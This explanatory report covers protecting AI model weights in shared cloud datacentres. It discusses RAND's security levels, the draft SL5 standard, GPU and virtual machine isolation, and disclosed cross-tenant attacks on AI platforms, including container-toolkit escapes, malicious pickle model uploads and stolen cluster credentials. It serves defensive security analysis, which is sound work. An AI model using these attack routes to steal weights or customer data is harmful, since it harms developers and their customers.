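# Dedicated hardware for AI model weights in shared datacentres

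## What does it mean to keep model weights on hardware no one else uses?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Many developers keep their weights in datacentres where a cloud provider rents machines to many organisations, called tenants. A system that serves several tenants at once is multi-tenant. Dedicated hardware means devices that hold only one organisation's workloads. The term is vague unless one specifies which devices are dedicated. A developer may have sole use of a graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI) inside a machine that other tenants also use, or sole use of a machine on a network shared with other tenants' machines.

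### Why a copy is valuable, and what else can leak

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind it. The thief still needs the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged, and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures are for 2023 models, but training costs so much more than running a model that newer figures would hardly change the argument. If a developer has already published its weights, there is no point in guarding a particular copy, and only the customers' data remains to protect.

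Sharing hardware can cause three kinds of loss: theft of the weights, exposure of a customer's data, and disclosure of secondary facts such as the model's architecture. These differ greatly in how much information has to escape. RAND estimates that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, and says this helps defenders because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. A customer's prompt, or a document attached to it, may be a few kilobytes. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, as RAND points out, and a thief who already has the weights might infer much of it from their structure.

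A leak of one megabyte per second would take about eleven and a half days to expose one terabyte of model weights, but a hundredth of a second to expose a ten-kilobyte customer prompt. A leak too slow to threaten the weights can therefore still reveal customers' prompts.

### Where the copies sit

A developer with a 1-terabyte model might rent machines with eight GPUs each. The weights begin as files in a storage service. When a machine starts up to serve the model, it fetches the files over the datacentre's network and loads them into accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the GPUs, often through the machine's ordinary host memory. On the P6-B300 machines of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the link to storage runs at 300 gigabits per second, so loading the whole model would take about 27 seconds. A faster route to a file system for large clusters reaches 1.2 terabits per second, which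 would cut the time to about 7 seconds. An attacker who controlled the machine could use the same bandwidth to copy the weights, if they had somewhere inside the datacentre to send them.

The number of machines needed for each copy of the model depends on the generation of GPU. The model's one terabyte is about 931 GiB, the binary unit used in AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances*. A machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs has 640 GiB of GPU memory, so the model needs two machines. One machine is enough with eight of the later H200s (1,128 GiB), B200s (1,432 GiB) or B300s (2,148 GiB). Some of the remaining memory holds the key-value cache, the intermediate results stored for each conversation in progress, so customers' data, in processed form, is in the same memory as the weights. If the developer spreads the model evenly over eight GPUs, each holds 125 GB, and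 an intruder who could read all of one GPU's memory would obtain an eighth of the model.

Developers commonly encrypt the stored weight files, which is called encryption at rest. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk or a storage account has the wrong permissions. It does not protect them in use, because the GPU multiplies them as unencrypted numbers. Software decrypts the weights once, on loading, and they stay readable in accelerator memory for as long as the model serves requests. Decrypting them in software for each use would be far too slow, since Microsoft lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 TB per second, at which a GPU reads its 125 GB share of the weights in about 26 milliseconds. Encrypting the network connection does not protect weights in use either. Confidential computing tries to protect them with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed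 to shut out the host's own software.

### How a provider divides a machine

Cloud providers rarely hand a tenant a bare computer. They divide it, and the strength of the dividing wall varies with the method.

A container is a packaged program that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, with other containers. One flaw in that kernel can affect all of them. A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into VMs and keeps them apart. *Workload Isolation*, guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA for operators of GPU clouds, cautions that isolation between containers may be less robust than what a hypervisor provides, and calls for each VM to belong to exactly one tenant. If an operator follows that advice, containers separate only a tenant's own programs from each other. Bare metal is a physical machine that the tenant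 uses without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA rates it best for isolation and highest in cost, and expects VMs to suit most needs.

In GPU passthrough, the hypervisor gives an entire physical GPU to one virtual machine, which then operates it directly. A GPU can read and write host memory without going through the CPU, so without a safeguard, a tenant who controls one might use it to reach another tenant's data. A hardware unit called the IOMMU prevents this by checking the addresses the GPU uses and confining it to the memory of its own virtual machine.

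The IOMMU does not control traffic between GPUs. Large machines connect their GPUs through a fast fabric such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and Red Hat, which sells software for running clouds, warns that GPUs belonging to different tenants may be able to communicate across it by default. The operator has to partition the fabric to match how the GPUs are divided among tenants, and make sure the scheduler, the software that assigns machines, follows that partition. Red Hat attributes most failures in shared GPU systems to mismatches between these layers. It gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible because separate teams often configure each layer.

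### The degrees of sharing

The table is ordered from the most sharing to the least. "Management plane" means the provider's systems for creating, monitoring, updating and reassigning machines.

| Arrangement | What one organisation has to itself | What it still shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| One model server | An account | The running program, its copy of the weights, accelerator memory and everything below |
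| Time-sliced GPU | Turns on the GPU and an allotment of its memory | The GPU's computing engines, caches and memory hardware; the host |
| MIG partition | A fixed slice of one GPU's computing units, cache and memory | The GPU's firmware, power supply and connection to the host; often its driver; the host |
| Whole GPU on a shared host | One or more complete GPUs | The hypervisor, host memory hardware, some processor cache, and the GPU fabric unless the operator partitions it |
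| Whole host | All processors, GPUs and memory in a machine | Network, storage service and management plane; the machine itself with earlier and later tenants |
| Rack or cage | A group of machines, perhaps with their local switches | The wider network, storage, management plane, and the room's power and cooling |
| Room | Everything behind one door | The building's entrances, power feeds, outside lines and staff; usually the management plane |
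| Site | The building and its equipment | The provider's remote management and staff, and the suppliers of hardware and software |

A model server with many customers divides the risks differently from the other arrangements. Customers send requests to one running copy of the model instead of renting their own machines. The service operator owns the weights and could lose them, while the customers mainly risk having their data exposed.

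With time slicing, several workloads take turns on one GPU. NVIDIA's technical brief on its virtual GPUs describes a hardware scheduler that limits how much processing each virtual machine gets while all of them share the same computing and copying engines. The IOMMU protects each machine's host memory. Red Hat cautions that operators cannot guarantee full isolation between processes on a time-sliced GPU, and recommends the method for development work and short bursts of demand.

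MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) is NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU into partitions, up to seven on current models, each with its own share of compute and memory. According to NVIDIA's guide to the feature, each partition also has its own ports on the chip's internal switch, level-2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to memory. NVIDIA's product page calls the partitions fully isolated. Red Hat agrees about compute and memory but adds that partitions share the GPU driver, the software through which programs control the chip. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the hardware paths may be separate while a flaw in the shared driver could still breach the isolation between partitions.

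Time slicing and MIG are unlikely to affect the developer with the 1 TB model. The model needs all eight GPUs, and a seventh of an H200 holds at most about 20 GB, a fiftieth of the weights. These modes matter to organisations with small models. AWS, for instance, rents out an eighth of an NVIDIA L4, with less than 3 GiB of memory.

A tenant with a whole GPU on a shared host still shares the physical machine with other tenants' workloads, called co-resident neighbours. How much hardware they share depends on the provider. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes strict separation for its standard virtual machines. The hypervisor reserves processor cores and memory for each virtual machine as long as it runs, so neighbours never share a core or the two levels of cache closest to it. They may share parts of the last-level cache, a larger store that serves many cores. A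 virtual machine half the size of a typical two-processor Intel server fills one processor, so it doesn't share that cache either. This is AWS's account of its own design, and other providers may not follow it.

### Which rented machines fill a host

A tenant can end up alone on a host by renting a machine large enough to fill it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host instance capacity configurations* describes an ordinary server whose 48 cores hold up to six virtual machines of eight cores each. In their documentation, providers differ in how much they promise for GPU machines.

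Google Cloud gives the clearest information, publishing the maximum number of virtual machines for each type of server that a customer can reserve whole. A3 High and A3 Mega servers both have eight H100s, but an A3 High server can host up to eight virtual machines and an A3 Mega server only one. A customer on A3 Mega is therefore alone on the host, while one renting a single-GPU A3 High machine may have up to seven neighbours unless it reserves the whole server, which Google calls sole tenancy. Google does not offer sole tenancy for the A3 Ultra, A4 or A4X series. Its list of machine types shows that the A4 uses B200 GPUs and the A4X uses the GB200. On this newer hardware, a customer has to rely on its virtual machine filling the host, which is likely for the large sizes but not guaranteed by sole tenancy.

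AWS lists its H200 and B300 machines only in an eight-GPU size. It offers the B200 in an eight-GPU machine and in a four-GPU machine that pairs it with NVIDIA's Grace processor. The H100 comes in an eight-GPU size with 2,048 GiB of host memory and a one-GPU size with exactly an eighth of that memory. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025) announced the smaller size in August 2025. These proportions suggest that the larger size fills a host and that several of the smaller ones fit on one, though AWS's specifications do not guarantee either. Customers can normally avoid sharing a server by reserving a whole one through AWS's Dedicated Hosts feature, but AWS does not support this for machines with any of these GPUs.

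Microsoft uses an "i" in a virtual machine's name to mark an isolated size, according to its *Azure virtual machine sizes naming conventions*, and guarantees in *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* that a machine of an isolated size is the only one on its server. The eight-GPU H200 machine, ND96isr_H200_v5, has an "i" in its name, as does NC80adis, the larger of two smaller H100 machines. NC40ads, which has half the processors and memory of NC80adis, does not. However, Microsoft's published list of isolated sizes contains no GPU machines. The names are good evidence that a machine has the server to itself, but a developer whose security depends on this would do well to get the guarantee in writing.

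### What a whole host leaves shared

The developer in the example uses eight-GPU machines and probably already has each one to itself. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement where possible, both for security and because the GPUs work together most efficiently this way. Demanding "dedicated hosts" may therefore change little for frontier developers, and most of the remaining sharing happens outside the host.

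The network is the largest part that customers still share. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025) describes clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, and Microsoft gives each GPU in its H100 machines a 400-gigabit connection to a network that can join thousands. When the 1 TB model runs on two H100 machines, intermediate results cross such a network for every token, and the provider's switches and their configuration keep tenants apart. Likewise, the access rules of a shared storage service protect the stored copy of the weights.

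Some of the provider's equipment also sits inside the rented machine. AWS handles storage and networking on cards it designs. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, these cards usually sit in the same enclosure as the customer's main board and run firmware that AWS maintains. AWS's *Host and Instance Features* states that AWS operators can act on a host only through a small set of predefined functions, without an interactive login. This limits the management plane's access to the machine but does not eliminate it.

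Hosts also pass from one tenant to the next. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe memory, erase local drives and restore the firmware of every device to a known good state between tenants. A tenant with a machine to itself still relies on the provider to do this before its tenancy starts and again after it ends.

A dedicated rack, cage or room mainly limits who has physical access to the machines, and may also give the tenant control of some network equipment. In some rack-scale systems, the GPU fabric connects several machines, so a tenant with only one machine may still share the fabric with neighbours. The rack is therefore the natural unit to reserve in those systems. A dedicated site has no other tenants, but if the provider still operates it, the staff and remote systems that manage the provider's shared datacentres may still have access to the machines holding the weights.

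## Who asks for dedicated hardware, and against which attackers?

How much of a datacentre a developer needs to itself depends on who might attack it. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop, and lists the measures it thinks a developer needs at each one. It first calls for dedicated machines at SL3. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so SL4 and SL5 also require dedicated machines.

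| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights may be stored |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every target at random | Mostly on ordinary cloud machines |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | On servers only, never laptops; an ordinary cloud datacentre is acceptable |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | On machines free of other organisations and of less-secure uses; any cloud network reserved for sensitive data |
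| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | In a physically separate setup, with at least its own room |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | On a completely isolated network, or in tamper-proof devices that never release the weights |

RAND regards the ordinary cloud as a benefit at the two lowest levels, because organisations gain various protections just by using a modern provider.

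### The rule on devices at SL3

The SL3 rule applies to every device that stores weights or "information critical for weight security", such as encryption keys. RAND does not allow less-secure applications on these devices and specifically rules out sharing them with other organisations, which it notes is common among cloud providers.

The rule also restricts what a developer does with its own machines. A developer that rents a host for its sole use still breaks the rule if it runs an internal website beside the model, because anyone who breaks into the website is then on the same machine as the weights.

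The rule may also affect storage. Even if the developer with the 1 TB model is the only customer on its hosts, its weight files start out in a shared storage service. Read literally, the rule requires dedicated storage servers for those files. It would also exclude a key management service whose machines hold other customers' keys, although RAND asks developers to keep their keys in a key management system from SL2 onwards.

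RAND's method suggests why the rule enters at SL3. RAND generally placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it prevents, then adjusted the lists with experts. An SL2 attacker mostly looks for easy targets. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. They may be employees, may have studied the system for longer than its developers, or may have zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. An attacker with a zero-day in a hypervisor could rent a virtual machine and try to break into a neighbour's from there. Prompt updates do not help against a flaw that nobody has fixed, but keeping the attacker off the host blocks this route. Doing so also fits RAND's main theme for SL3, which is to reduce the number of places where an attacker can try to get in.

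Insiders are the other new threat at this level. RAND asked experts to score how likely different attackers were to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. The experts gave the two weakest classes of attacker a 1 for bribing an employee, meaning at most a 20 percent chance of success, and gave the class that SL3 addresses a 4, meaning 60 to 80 percent. A dedicated machine helps if the bribed employee can reach only a less sensitive program that would otherwise have shared a machine with the weights. It doesn't help if the employee already has access to the weights, so RAND relies on other measures for that case, such as software that lets researchers use the weights without copying them and a limit of 20 on the number of people who can make copies.

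The rule covers keys because a thief who has the encrypted weights and the key can decrypt them. Keys are also far easier to leak than weights. RAND asks for encryption of at least 256-bit strength, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, far smaller than a typical customer's prompt. The thief would still have to copy the encrypted file, which is as large as the weights. But an organisation that trusts its encryption may guard encrypted backups less carefully, and a thief who has already taken one needs only the key.

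### A cloud reserved for sensitive data

At SL3, RAND separately calls for developers who keep weights with a cloud provider to use a network dedicated to sensitive data. Its example is AWS GovCloud, as opposed to standard AWS.

GovCloud has many tenants. AWS offers it to US federal, state and local agencies, contractors, educational institutions and other US customers with sensitive workloads. Some of these tenants host others. For example, Cloud.gov, a US government platform that hosts agencies' applications, runs on GovCloud, according to *Cloud.gov Infrastructure*.

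A developer can therefore meet either of RAND's two demands without meeting the other. Renting part of a host in GovCloud puts it on a network for sensitive data, but it may share the machine with a university or a contractor. If it rents a whole host in a standard AWS region, it has the machine to itself, but the network is open to the general public.

AWS restricts GovCloud accounts to US persons who are not subject to export restrictions, and only US citizens maintain the regions. This makes it harder for a foreign criminal group to become a tenant, although the group could still break into a legitimate tenant's account. AWS says GovCloud has the same high level of security as its other regions. It also says that support requests may by default go to engineers outside the United States, while US-based engineers handle those that need access to restricted resources.

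### The Defense Department's separation rules

The US Department of Defense (DoD) had to decide which organisations could share cloud hardware long before AI developers did. It sorts cloud services by Impact Level. According to AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, Level 2 includes data cleared for public release, Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

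Physical separation becomes mandatory at Level 5. According to Microsoft's summary of the rule, the provider must physically separate Defense Department and other federal tenants from everyone else, including state and local governments, but can use software to separate the federal tenants from one another. InfusionPoints (2024), a consultancy, reported that a revision of the rules kept this requirement and still called for strong virtual isolation at Level 4. The revision no longer listed as acceptable an earlier option of running Level 5 workloads on physically separate computers and storage inside a Level 4 service.

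AWS GovCloud is authorised for Level 5, but it admits state agencies and universities. Its admission rules therefore cannot provide the separation that Level 5 requires, and AWS must provide it some other way within the region. A developer that chooses GovCloud for its Level 5 status would need to ask whether its own machines are separated in the same way.

The Defense Department's rule supports the idea that software barriers are not enough between an organisation and outsiders. It is less strict than RAND's, because it lets federal agencies share machines with each other. Those agencies belong to the same government and have broadly common interests, whereas a cloud reserved for AI developers would put each one beside the competitors with the most to gain from its weights. RAND's limit of one organisation per machine therefore suits AI developers better.

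Separated tenants also still share the provider's own systems. Under DoD (2025), before a service is authorised at Level 4 or 5, reviewers must consider how its management and monitoring systems connect to the provider's corporate network or general commercial management plane. The department sets no specific requirement for these connections, so reviewers must use their own judgement. They also consider who operates the service. At Level 6, both facilities and staff need security clearances, and a provider cannot start clearing a facility until it has a contract that requires it.

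### Separate rooms and isolated networks

SL4 addresses attackers who can mount a serious operation more than a hundred times a year. At this level, RAND wants the weights kept only in "protected setups", physically separate from the outside world. A setup can be as small as one dedicated server or as large as a whole datacentre. All traffic in or out passes through a few defined connections. These run through simple, specialised hardware that cannot execute arbitrary programs and that limits how fast data can leave.

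The separate room protects against eavesdropping. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby device can pick up and sometimes decode. At SL3 the danger from a neighbour comes through a shared machine, but at SL4 a neighbour's equipment in the next rack could be picking up these signals. RAND therefore recommends keeping the weights out of any room with untrusted devices, out of view of windows, and away from thin walls shared with an untrusted space. It concludes that a cloud service is not secure enough unless the organisation's hardware has at least a separate room.

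RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these demands, though "a more boutique service" might. Its other SL4 measures include never giving third parties access to the protected setup, and letting one or two people enter it only with further approval. These rules are hard to follow in an ordinary datacentre, where the provider's technicians need to enter the halls to repair equipment for all their customers. At SL4, RAND also asks for confidential computing, once it is available.

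RAND allows two ways of storing the weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network, where several people must review and approve anything that leaves. The other is a device modelled on hardware security modules, which hold valuable cryptographic keys and use them on request without disclosing them. The AI equivalent would run the model and return its answers, but could not output the weights.

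RAND expected developers to train models on isolated networks but serve them from these devices, because customers must be able to reach a model in production. In 2024 it knew of no such device and judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### The draft SL5 standard and its Weight Enclaves

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from AI developers. The Task Force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware.

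The expected attacker in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The draft is intended mainly for an AI developer close to fully automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from selling access to it.

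This assumption shapes the design of the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. That works for internal research but not for a public chatbot. RAND had assumed that most frontier models need to be available online, and proposed its special devices for that purpose. The draft covers training and internal use, so a developer following it would need another arrangement for models that serve the public.

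The SL5 Network can link several sites through encrypted connections. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which contain the machines that need direct access to the protected models for training, running, fine-tuning or studying them. Thiergart and colleagues set these conditions for an enclave:

- It occupies a single physical facility and has no direct network link to another enclave.
- It runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside it.
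- A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth makes copying the weights too slow to be useful, even if nobody notices the attempt.
- Any transfer too large for that limit travels on encrypted physical media.

Staff elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send requests to a model without gaining access to its weights. Experiments that the model designs and runs itself take place in confined environments outside the enclave. The bandwidth limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not.

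In practice, these conditions exclude other tenants. Another organisation's program could run in an enclave only if the developer had tested and signed it, and someone with the highest internal clearance would have to escort visitors at all times. The enclave also keeps out the developer's own less sensitive systems, as RAND's rule against less-secure uses does at SL3, but it separates them by network and building as well as by machine.

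The single-facility condition could hinder developers that train one model across several datacentres, because they have to exchange large amounts of data between sites continually. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make such training infeasible, and suggest, as a speculative example, carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media. They leave open whether an encrypted long-distance link could resist a state attacker.

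The complete standard will build on the Defense Department's Level 6 for its other controls. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

### How much evidence supports the levels

RAND based its levels on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. It also reviewed published literature and looked for real cases of each type of attack. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND combined their answers into what it calls a "center of mass" instead of calculating an average. It then assigned measures to levels through repeated consultation and compromise. The levels therefore reflect what informed people think a developer needs, not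 a measurement of how many thefts a dedicated machine would prevent.

Better data would be hard to get. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of public incidents would therefore underestimate how often the most capable attackers strike.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some thought SL3 should be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what was possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a separate room adds little to dedicated machines. If the second is right, the room may still stop lesser attackers, but not the ones SL5 is meant for.

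Two of the threats on which the experts' opinions varied most bear directly on shared hardware: side-channel attacks, in which a neighbour infers secrets from signals such as timing, and access to large numbers of zero-days. The experts also agreed more easily on which measures belonged at a level than on which ones contributed most to security. RAND's list is therefore good evidence that specialists consider dedicated machines a sensible precaution at SL3, but weak evidence of how much security they add.

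The SL5 draft provides only limited independent support. Thiergart and colleagues thank at least three contributors who also appear in RAND's acknowledgements: Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Vijay Bolina (formerly Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly Google Cloud). Agreement between the two documents therefore partly reflects the same people's views.

### What developers' policies promise

Frontier developers publish policies that tie security requirements to what a model can do. In 2024 RAND cited Anthropic's September 2023 policy and OpenAI's December 2023 policy as examples. It observed that such policies often defined a security level by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. RAND offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint for those plans.

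A developer can promise to withstand a certain kind of attacker without committing to particular hardware. For example, it could promise to resist crime syndicates and still keep its keys on machines shared with other organisations, if it believed its other defences were sufficient. RAND's levels would allow this, because RAND presents them as guidance and accepts that an organisation may reach the same goals in a slightly different way.

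Security staff have been willing to help write stricter rules. Thiergart and colleagues thank Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. They add that being thanked does not necessarily mean a person endorses everything in the draft, and does not bind that person's employer. A customer or regulator that wants dedicated hardware would have to ask for it explicitly and specify whether the promise covers the storage servers and the machines that hold the keys as well as the GPUs.

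## How can one cloud customer break into another's workload through software?

A cloud provider already lets its tenants run code in the datacentre, whereas an outside attacker must first find a flaw that allows this. A malicious tenant only has to get from its own program to another tenant's data. Researchers have shown how to do this on several commercial AI platforms since 2024, and most of their attacks would have worked even if the victim's model had been on a different machine.

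### From one tenant's program to another's weights

Platforms that run many customers' models usually put each model in a container. A system called Kubernetes then distributes the containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and gives each container the passwords and keys it needs, called secrets. Each machine, or node, may be a physical computer or a virtual machine.

An attacker can try to break out of the container into the host. Some of the programs that set up containers run on the host with full administrative rights, called root. A flaw in one of them, or in the shared kernel, may give the attacker root too. The attacker can then read the files and memory of every other container on the host, including the weights of another customer's model.

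An attacker can also stay inside the container and use the network. A platform's customers typically share storage, a registry of images (the packaged software that containers start from), and a service that administers the cluster. An attacker can read other customers' data on any of these systems that does not check who is connecting, or for which the attacker finds a valid password.

Breaking into the host often makes the network route easier, because the host stores the credentials it uses to reach the rest of the platform. If one of those credentials opens the storage service, a thief can download the original weight files instead of extracting them from GPU memory. Downloading the 1 TB model at one gigabit per second would still take about two and a quarter hours, which gives defenders some time to notice. An egress limit, such as the bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft, could make the download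 take far longer.

### Why AI platforms run strangers' code

Every cloud runs its customers' programs, but an AI platform may also run code hidden in a model that a customer uploads. Many model files can carry code as well as the model's numbers. Pickle, a format that the PyTorch framework has long used for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can include a command to run any program. Loading the file is enough to execute that command.

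In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz tried to break into other customers' workloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing and running models. Its researchers added their own code to a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, uploaded it as a private model and asked the site to run it. The code then ran on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled the ones it considered dangerous, but it still ran them because many users relied on the format.

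Hugging Face replied that it had considered banning pickle but had instead chosen scans, warnings and stronger separation of the areas where models run. It also promotes Safetensors, a format one of its engineers developed, which holds the numbers and a description of their layout but no code. Pickle has been slow to disappear, and in September 2025 Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still called it a pervasive security issue. The scanner it announced can block any component that isn't on a list of safe ones, which is stricter than searching a file for known malware.

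A safer file format would solve only part of the problem, because many platforms accept entire programs. Replicate, a service for running models, accepts models packaged as containers, and SAP AI Core lets customers define their own training jobs. An attacker can start running code on these services without exploiting a flaw. A developer that rents whole machines and loads only its own models keeps other customers' code off the machines that hold its weights, but it may still depend on services that run such code elsewhere.

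### Breaking out of the container

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host connects it to the GPU's driver. On NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this. Many managed AI services use the toolkit, and part of it runs as root, so a single flaw can expose many platforms at once. Wiz's researchers found two such flaws, both listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

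The earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked a whole set of file locations before connecting any of them to the container, as *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) explains. Connecting one location could change where the next one led after it had already been checked. A specially built image could exploit this to gain access to the host's file system. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

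Ben-Sasson and Riancho used the flaw on two commercial platforms. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host's files included powerful credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 nodes. Those credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. On Replicate, the host's files led to the password for a central database that handled customers' requests.

CVE-2025-23266 was simpler to exploit. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host as root. This program took some of its settings from the container's image, so whoever built the image could make it load their own code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and lists every version up to 1.17.7 as affected, although the older versions were vulnerable in only one mode. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on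 July 15. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, includes a July 18 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recorded no exploitation. Wiz had publicly described the method only one day earlier, so the assessment is too early to show whether anyone used the flaw against operators who were slow to update.

A dedicated machine would have stopped an attacker from using either flaw to read a neighbour's memory, because no other customer would have been on the host. But it would not have stopped the attack on DigitalOcean from spreading, because the researchers could have found the same kind of credentials on a node that ran only their own container and used them to reach customers on other nodes.

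Wiz concludes that a platform should never rely on containers alone to separate tenants, and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. If each tenant has its own virtual machine, as NVIDIA advises, an attacker who breaks out of a container gains root only on that virtual machine. They would then need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach another tenant. The hypervisor is usually harder to attack because it offers virtual machines far fewer functions to call than the several hundred a Linux kernel offers containers.

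None of the attacks in this section broke a hypervisor, so they are strong evidence for giving each tenant a virtual machine but weaker evidence for giving each tenant a physical server. The case for a physical server depends on attackers who can get past the hypervisor, either with a zero-day, which SL3 attackers may have, or through the hardware, for example by flipping bits in memory (Rowhammer). An attacker who escapes the hypervisor may gain control of every virtual machine on the host. If all of those machines belong to the attacker, the escape doesn't directly expose another tenant's weights, though the host's credentials might still be worth stealing.

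### Crossing between tenants without sharing a machine

The attack on SAP AI Core is the clearest example of one that hardly depended on where the victim's workload ran. *SAPwned* describes how Wiz researchers signed up as ordinary customers and ran a training job. A network filter limited the job to a few permitted connections, but the filter exempted its own traffic, and SAP's settings let a customer's program run under the filter's user identity. By using that identity, the researchers could connect to the rest of the internal network.

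Several systems there required no password. Six file stores held code and training data in folders sorted by customer number. A service for installing software exposed passwords for SAP's collections of container images. It also let the researchers install their own program with full control of the cluster, which would have let an attacker steal customers' models and datasets. They could also read the secrets that customers had stored for other services, which they confirmed using their own account's keys for AWS and other providers.

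Separate servers for each customer would not have stopped this, because the file stores were elsewhere on the network and someone who controls a cluster controls all its machines. The stolen keys also open accounts outside SAP. A developer could keep its weights on a dedicated machine at AWS and still lose them if it had given a less secure service a key to the storage that holds the weight files.

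Wiz reported its findings to SAP on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw three weeks later, but Wiz used two new flaws to get around the fix, and SAP finished the repairs on May 15. In Wiz's view, requiring passwords on the internal systems could have reduced a takeover of the whole service to a minor incident. Passwords would also have been far cheaper than new hardware and more effective against this attack.

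Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* found that Replicate queued requests from many customers in one shared database. A trusted Replicate program, already logged in to that database, ran beside each customer's container and shared its network connection. The program's traffic to the database was unencrypted, so the researchers could insert their own commands into it without knowing the password. They tested this on a second account of their own, where they diverted a request, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

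An attacker could also have queried other customers' private models. This is less serious than stealing the weights, since the model stays on the platform and the attacker can use it only while the access lasts. But it could have been just as serious for customers who had put confidential text in their prompts.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), Replicate acknowledges that it knew it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought the isolation between containers gave it more time. It had overlooked that the customer's container and the trusted program shared a network. On February 2, 2024, less than a day after talking to Wiz, Replicate removed the privileges that the attack depended on, and it has encrypted all internal traffic from model containers since February 20. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

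The password that Ben-Sasson and Riancho obtained through the Container Toolkit flaw gave access to the same kind of central queue. Replicate's repairs had dealt with eavesdropping on the network, but an attacker who could read the host's files did not need to eavesdrop. A dedicated machine would probably not have helped in either case, because even a machine with a single customer needs a program that can log in to the queue and fetch that customer's requests.

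Wiz found two similar weaknesses at Hugging Face. The company ran its models on AWS, where each machine, or node, can look up its own identity and permissions from a local service. Wiz's container could use that service too. Wiz posed as the node, listed the containers running across the cluster and obtained secrets. Wiz says this gave it potential access to other customers' models, but it demonstrated only that the secrets let it move further into the cluster. A dedicated node would have kept other customers' containers off the machine, but the node's identity would have been just as useful to an attacker elsewhere.

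The other weakness was in Spaces, where customers host AI applications. While Hugging Face was building an application for Wiz's researchers, the researchers' code could connect to an internal registry of many customers' container images, and they found they could read and overwrite all of them. If an attacker had replaced an image, the victim's own machine could have run the altered program the next time it started the application. Dedicated hardware does not prevent this, because the attacker's code arrives as part of the tenant's own software. The draft SL5 standard addresses this danger by requiring machines that hold weights to run only software the developer has tested and signed. Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues in Wiz's research.

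Wiz has a commercial interest in findings that sound alarming, because it sells cloud security products and Hugging Face is one of its customers. There is little doubt that the flaws were real, since the affected companies acknowledged and fixed them. It is much harder to judge how common such flaws are, because one company's researchers did all of this work and chose which platforms to examine, and platforms that resisted them would be less likely to appear in a published report.

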